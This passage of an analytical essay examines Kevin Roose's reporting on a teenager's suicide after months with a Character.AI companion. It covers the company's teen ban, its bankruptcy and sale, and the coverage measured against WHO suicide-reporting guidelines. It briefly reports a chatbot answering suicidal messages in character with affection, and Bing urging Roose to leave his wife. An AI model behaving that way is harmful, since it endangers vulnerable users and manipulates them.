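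Character.AI soon went well beyond SB 243. On 29 October 2025 it announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations with its chatbots by 25 November, and would limit their time until then, starting at two hours a day. It also promised a separate version for teenagers. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) attributed the decision to pressure from lawmakers and many lawsuits. KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* comes closest to crediting journalists, since it mentions news reports about teenagers who had become suicidal, but it doesn't single out Roose's article. By then there were other cases and reports.

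Child-safety advocates praised the ban, but Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported doubts about how the company would verify ages. According to the company, fewer than 10% of its users said they were under 18, but that figure leaves out children who claimed to be adults when they signed up.

The ban also carried a risk. Jodi Halpern, a bioethicist at the University of California, Berkeley, told KQED that children might feel as though a best friend or boyfriend had just died, and that some suicidal behaviour had followed the abrupt loss of a chatbot. Setzer's journal from the days after his mother took his phone fits that description. The more attached a teenager is to a chatbot, the stronger the case for ending the relationship, but the more dangerous it may be to end it suddenly. It was sensible for Character.AI to reduce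 teenagers' hours over four weeks, though it would have been wise to notify parents as well.

*Hard Fork* covered the ban two days after the announcement, in *Character.AI’s Teen Chatbot Crackdown + Elon Musk Groks Wikipedia* (2025). The episode description called the ban "a major development in the world of chatbots and child safety". According to a summary of the discussion, the hosts did not expect it to change the rest of the industry straight away, and noted that Character.AI had been in decline since its founders left.

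### The bankruptcy

Character Technologies, the company behind the app, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, aiming to sell itself under court supervision. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), it blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". In a court application the next day, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company said that high costs, together with possible liabilities from litigation and dealings with regulators, had contributed to its failure to generate enough cash. It didn't mention press coverage in either statement.

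*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) gives the winning bid for the app, brand and AI models as just over $32 million in cash and other consideration, a small fraction of the company's 2023 valuation. Disney is to pay another $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the technology. The winning bidder, Smirks and Pangs, is a new company that belongs to a fund run by the New York investment firm Octave Advisors.

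The sale has revived a question Roose asked Cardinell in the spring of 2024 about what happens to the intimate things people tell their companions. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports that 42 state attorneys general moved to block the sale over children's privacy. They say the data includes chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, of which 2.1 million belong to minors. A Delaware court is due to decide on 7 and 8 December 2026 whether the deals go through, according to Faisal (2026), in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*.

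## How the reporting was judged and used

The column started many arguments, but few were about Roose's journalism. Some people were angry at Character.AI, while others blamed Garcia or suspected her of suing for the money. Even the published critics, such as Read, Freethink and the law scholars at Techdirt, mainly disputed what had caused Setzer's death. The most direct opinions of the journalism are short comments by individual readers.

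### Anger at the company and the parents

*Character.AI Teen Suicide Lawsuit*, an entry on the internet culture site Know Your Meme, collects some early reactions from X. On the evening before the column came out, a user posted screenshots in which searches for Targaryen bots on Character.AI found nothing. More than 410 people liked the post. Roose had already asked the company about one of those bots, so it probably removed them because it expected the story. The next morning the company posted its condolences, and another user replied that its product had "convinced a teen to suicide", which Roose had not claimed. About 20 people liked that reply.

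Some readers elsewhere blamed the family. The first commenter under Slashdot's summary accused Garcia of diverting her guilt and trying to get rich, though others defended her. Commenters on the law blog Simple Justice were also divided under its post *Tuesday Talk: Is AI To Blame For Teen’s Suicide?* One suspected the parents of suing to shift responsibility away from themselves. Another wrote that if your child dies, you have failed as a parent. A third asked how any ordinary parent could have known what the bot would do. None of these few commenters judged Roose's reporting.

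Some commenters on the blog Simple Justice may have been reacting to a shortened version of Roose's article. The blogger quoted Roose's line that the parents had no idea their son had fallen for a chatbot, but left out the therapist they had found for him. Chris Halkides, the biochemistry professor who had suggested the topic, pointed this out in the comments, citing another news outlet. Another commenter asserted that Character.AI had added a system for recognising suicidal messages long before Setzer died. Roose had reported that the pop-ups responding to such messages were not active when Setzer died, but the blogger left out that passage too.

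### Comments on the journalism

One Slashdot reader accused The New York Times of "journalistic irresponsibility". He complained that the article didn't show that the chatbot had encouraged suicide or describe any warning signs, and he doubted that the paper would have covered a teenager harmed by strangers on Discord. But he also said he was trying to get past a paywall to read the article. The column describes warning signs, including Setzer's withdrawal and falling grades. The reader was right that Roose hadn't shown that the chatbot encouraged suicide, but Roose hadn't alleged that it did.

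The other complaint came from a reader of Read's newsletter, who remembered Roose as someone who "got really sucked in by a chatbot" and said he was now covering an environment that "his credulous reportage" had created. This is almost certainly about his February 2023 column on Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had tried to persuade him to leave his wife. Defector's *Toward A Theory Of Kevin Roose* (2025), a hostile essay on his technology coverage, mocks the same column. Holding Roose responsible for the companion industry is a stretch, since it had founders and investors promoting it. Even if he was credulous about Bing, he wasn't about Character.AI in October 2024, when he tested the app himself and reported that the pop-up didn't appear.

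Direct praise is just as scarce. The clearest example is from a colleague, Newton, who told Roose and Segall on The New York Times podcast that their reporting had shown major safety failures. He was also glad that Roose had mentioned the gun. Read called the story "heartbreaking", but the word describes what happened more than how Roose told it.

### The suicide-reporting guidelines

Health bodies publish advice for journalists on covering suicide, which is a stricter test of the reporting than the comments. The best-known international version is *Preventing suicide* (2023), which the World Health Organization produced with the International Association for Suicide Prevention. Newspapers don't have to follow it. Roose followed some of it but went against several of its main recommendations.

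The coverage most clearly breached WHO guidance by publishing Setzer's last messages. WHO tells journalists not to publish final texts, even when they are already public, because a news story reaches a different audience. Roose opened the article with messages from Setzer's last day and printed the final exchange just before describing his death. The podcast episode repeated that exchange twice, once in Roose's summary and once in the clip from Segall's interview.

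The journal is harder to judge. The entry in the column is about feeling happier at home with Dany, and it isn't a suicide note in the ordinary sense. The entry Garcia read on the podcast, written a few days before the death, is much closer to one. WHO also warns against romanticising suicide, and Setzer's belief that he and the character he loved would live happily together is romantic whether or not a reporter endorses it.

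WHO advises reporters to leave out the method of suicide, or to mention it once, in general terms, in the middle of the story. Poynter (2018), a journalism institute, advises news organisations that feel compelled to include some detail to put it low in the story. Roose mentioned the method once, and not in the headline or the opening, but he described both the weapon and the act more exactly than he needed to. He said on The New York Times podcast that he had thought it important to include the gun. He was right, because it is a matter of public interest that the family's gun was within a 14-year-old's reach, but the other details add nothing to that point.

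Roose also named the room where Setzer died. This matters less, because the guidelines on location mostly cover bridges, stations and other public places that might attract more deaths. However, the Illinois Department of Public Health also lists location among the details to avoid.

WHO advises against using the word "suicide" in headlines, but it appears in both versions of Roose's headline and in the title of the podcast episode. Asking whether AI can be "blamed" also suggests a single cause, which the guidelines warn against. Roose did much better in the article itself, where he mentioned Setzer's diagnoses and his trouble at school and cautioned that adolescent mental health problems rarely have one cause. But that caution comes well after the account of the death, so readers who stopped after the first part would have missed it.

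The photographs seem to be a minor matter. WHO asks reporters to get the family's permission and advises against prominent pictures of the person who died. The column seems to have opened with a portrait of Setzer, since a caption near the top gives his name and age. Garcia very likely agreed to it, because she was giving interviews and showing reporters family photographs. The other captions describe pictures of her, the company's founders and a chat on her computer screen, and none describes the scene of the death.

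Roose put the crisis line at the end of the column, which WHO accepts, though it prefers the beginning. The podcast gave the number in its episode description. Roose also warned listeners before discussing the case, but read out the number only after describing how Setzer died. Neither piece included a suicide-prevention specialist or the story of someone who had come through a suicidal crisis, which is the kind of story WHO most wants journalists to tell.

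A year later, Barron opened his magazine article for the Times with a detailed scene in which the parents find their son. The scene is harder to defend than anything in Roose's column because readers learn nothing about the chatbot from it.

### The evidence on imitation

These rules rest on research into the link between media reports and later suicides. WHO counts more than 100 such studies, most of them from rich countries. *Patterns of suicide mortality in England and Wales* cites a meta-analysis of 31 studies, with data from 1947 to 2016, which found that suicides rise by an average of 13% in the month or two after sensational coverage of a celebrity's suicide, and that suicides by the reported method rise by an estimated 30%. *The Werther effect of celebrity suicides* (Ha and Yang, 2021) compared daily suicide counts in South Korea from 2005 to 2018 with the dates of heavily publicised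 cases. It found an average increase of 16.4% within a day of the reports, with younger people and women more affected.

The 13% figure doesn't apply to Roose's column because Setzer wasn't a celebrity. A study of youth suicide clusters by Gould and colleagues is more relevant. According to WHO, it found that the first death in a cluster was more often linked to newspaper stories that were prominent, used the word "suicide" in the headline, named the person, or gave details of the method or a note. Roose's column has several of these features. Part of the link may come from the deaths themselves, since an unusually dramatic death may attract both detailed coverage and imitation. But WHO also finds that the risk is greatest when readers identify with the person who died, and a lonely teenager with a chatbot companion could easily have identified with Setzer.

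None of this research measured the column's effect, and it gives no grounds for saying the column led to anyone's death. There is also much less evidence on whether guidelines prevent suicides than on whether bad reporting causes them. *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) pooled 15 before-and-after studies from 11 countries. After guidelines were released, news items were about a third more likely to leave out the method and 16% more likely to avoid blaming a single cause. Only three of the studies counted suicides, too few for a firm conclusion. Scotti Requena and colleagues still think guidelines are unlikely to do harm. Following them is therefore a sensible precaution where it takes little away from the story, as leaving out the method and the room would have.

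### Were the chats worth printing?

Leaving out the chats, as the guidelines advised, would have been a greater loss because they were the main evidence of how the product behaved. Without them, readers would have had to trust a grieving mother and her lawyers. The chats also helped the other side. Because Roose had printed them, Read could point out that the bot had tried to talk Setzer out of suicide. WHO's rule seems to be meant for a note or post that one person leaves behind, but a company's software wrote half of this conversation.

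This is a good argument for printing the earlier exchange, in which Setzer tells Dany that he has thoughts of suicide. That exchange wasn't a final message, and it shows the chatbot discouraging him while staying in character, which is the behaviour Roose and Newton objected to. The argument is weaker for the last exchange. Roose could have written that Setzer's words were indirect and that the chatbot answered with affection, and readers would have understood the problem. They couldn't have judged for themselves how ambiguous the wording was, which matters to the dispute about blame. But the people who needed the exact words were mostly lawyers and critics, who could have looked for them in the court filings. A national newspaper reaches many more people, some of them suicidal, so a paraphrase would have been better.

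### How independent was the reporting?

Roose was fairly open about the interests behind the story. He told readers about Garcia's media tour. Her lawyers would not have wanted him to mention a "doom-industrial complex" or to leave out the most damaging quotation in their complaint. The main gap was Segall's role as his friend and source, which he disclosed only on the podcast.

On 24 October, the day between the column and the Hard Fork episode, the Center for Humane Technology, the technical adviser on Garcia's side, released a podcast episode with Segall as the guest. The center's page for that episode, *When the "Person" Abusing Your Child is a Chatbot* (2024), stated as fact that chatbots had "abused and manipulated" Setzer and said that Segall had followed the case for months. The next day, on Hard Fork, she went further than either host in linking the app to his death, and nobody mentioned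 the center or her appearance on its podcast. Being a guest doesn't make her a partisan, but the connection would have been useful for listeners to know.

Roose gave the companies a chance to answer. Character.AI told him that its rules banned the promotion or depiction of suicide, and he reported the fact that most helped its case, that some of the messages had been edited. A Google spokesman said that the licensing deal covered only Character.AI's underlying models, not its chatbots or user data, and that Google had put none of the technology into its own products. Roose said on the podcast that Google wouldn't comment on the lawsuit.

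The column includes no independent source who had looked at the case. Maples was talking about companion apps in general. The column quotes Bergman, Garcia's lawyer, several times but neither names nor quotes the critics of such lawsuits. Its reliance on Garcia's memories is another weakness, since the WHO cautions that acute grief and hindsight can distort what bereaved people remember. Roose described her as "still processing what happened".

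Readers who are told about a source's interests can discount what she says, but they can't know by how much. So the column is reliable on what the chats contained and what the company said, but less so on what Setzer was like before he found the app.

### Where the article went

The day after Roose's column appeared, The Star carried it in Malaysia as *Can AI be blamed for a teen's suicide?* (2024). It also appears on the *Kevin Roose* page of WLRN, a public radio station in Florida. The Tech Justice Law Project, one of the groups representing Garcia, used the column as publicity in *NYT*, a short post with Roose's headline and a link to the group's complaint, and later reposted Barron's article as well. Lawyers routinely promote coverage that they think helps their case, so these posts are weak evidence about Roose's independence.

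Some who republished or retold the story dropped the parts that complicated it. The International Society for Presence Research, a scholarly society, reposted an abridged version in *Can AI, and our robot stories, be blamed for a teen’s suicide?* (2024). Its editor kept the full account of the death and the last messages but cut the section about the company, including its statement and the edited messages. Read and the blogger at Simple Justice also reprinted the death passage, and both left out the crisis line. Fortune, drawing on the podcast a few days later, wrote that Setzer "committed suicide" after the bot's last message. The WHO discourages that phrase because it implies a crime, and the sentence makes the message sound like the cause.

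Essayists used the case to make broader arguments. ISPR paired its abridgement with a 25 October column by Times opinion writer Ross Douthat. He argued that films and novels have prepared people for robots that can think but have to learn to feel, whereas chatbots express feeling fluently but, he assumes, have no self. He thought this was a problem for almost everyone who uses chatbots for long, not only for someone as vulnerable as Setzer. Roose had been more careful, cautioning that Setzer might not be typical even of young users.

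In *A 14-Year-Old Boy Killed Himself to Get Closer to a Chatbot*, Turkle and Pataranutaporn argue that talk of guardrails and age limits distracts from the more important point that artificial intimacy cannot replace human connection. Their description of Character.AI's size and market position is very close to Roose's, so they probably drew on his column. But their headline gives Setzer a single, definite motive. His journal offers some support for it, though Roose never stated it so flatly.

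On 16 September 2025, Torney (2025), in *Written Testimony of Robbie Torney*, told a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee that chatbots posed unacceptable risks to children, "with real harm already documented". The footnote to that sentence cites Roose's column first, then a later Times article about a teenager who had confided in ChatGPT. The column is good evidence that a boy died after months of intense use and that the app handled his suicidal thoughts badly. It doesn't establish that the app caused the harm, a question Roose had left open. Torney also called it "false and dangerous" for companies to claim that companions reduce loneliness and provide emotional support, although Roose had written in the column that such apps could offer limited emotional support.
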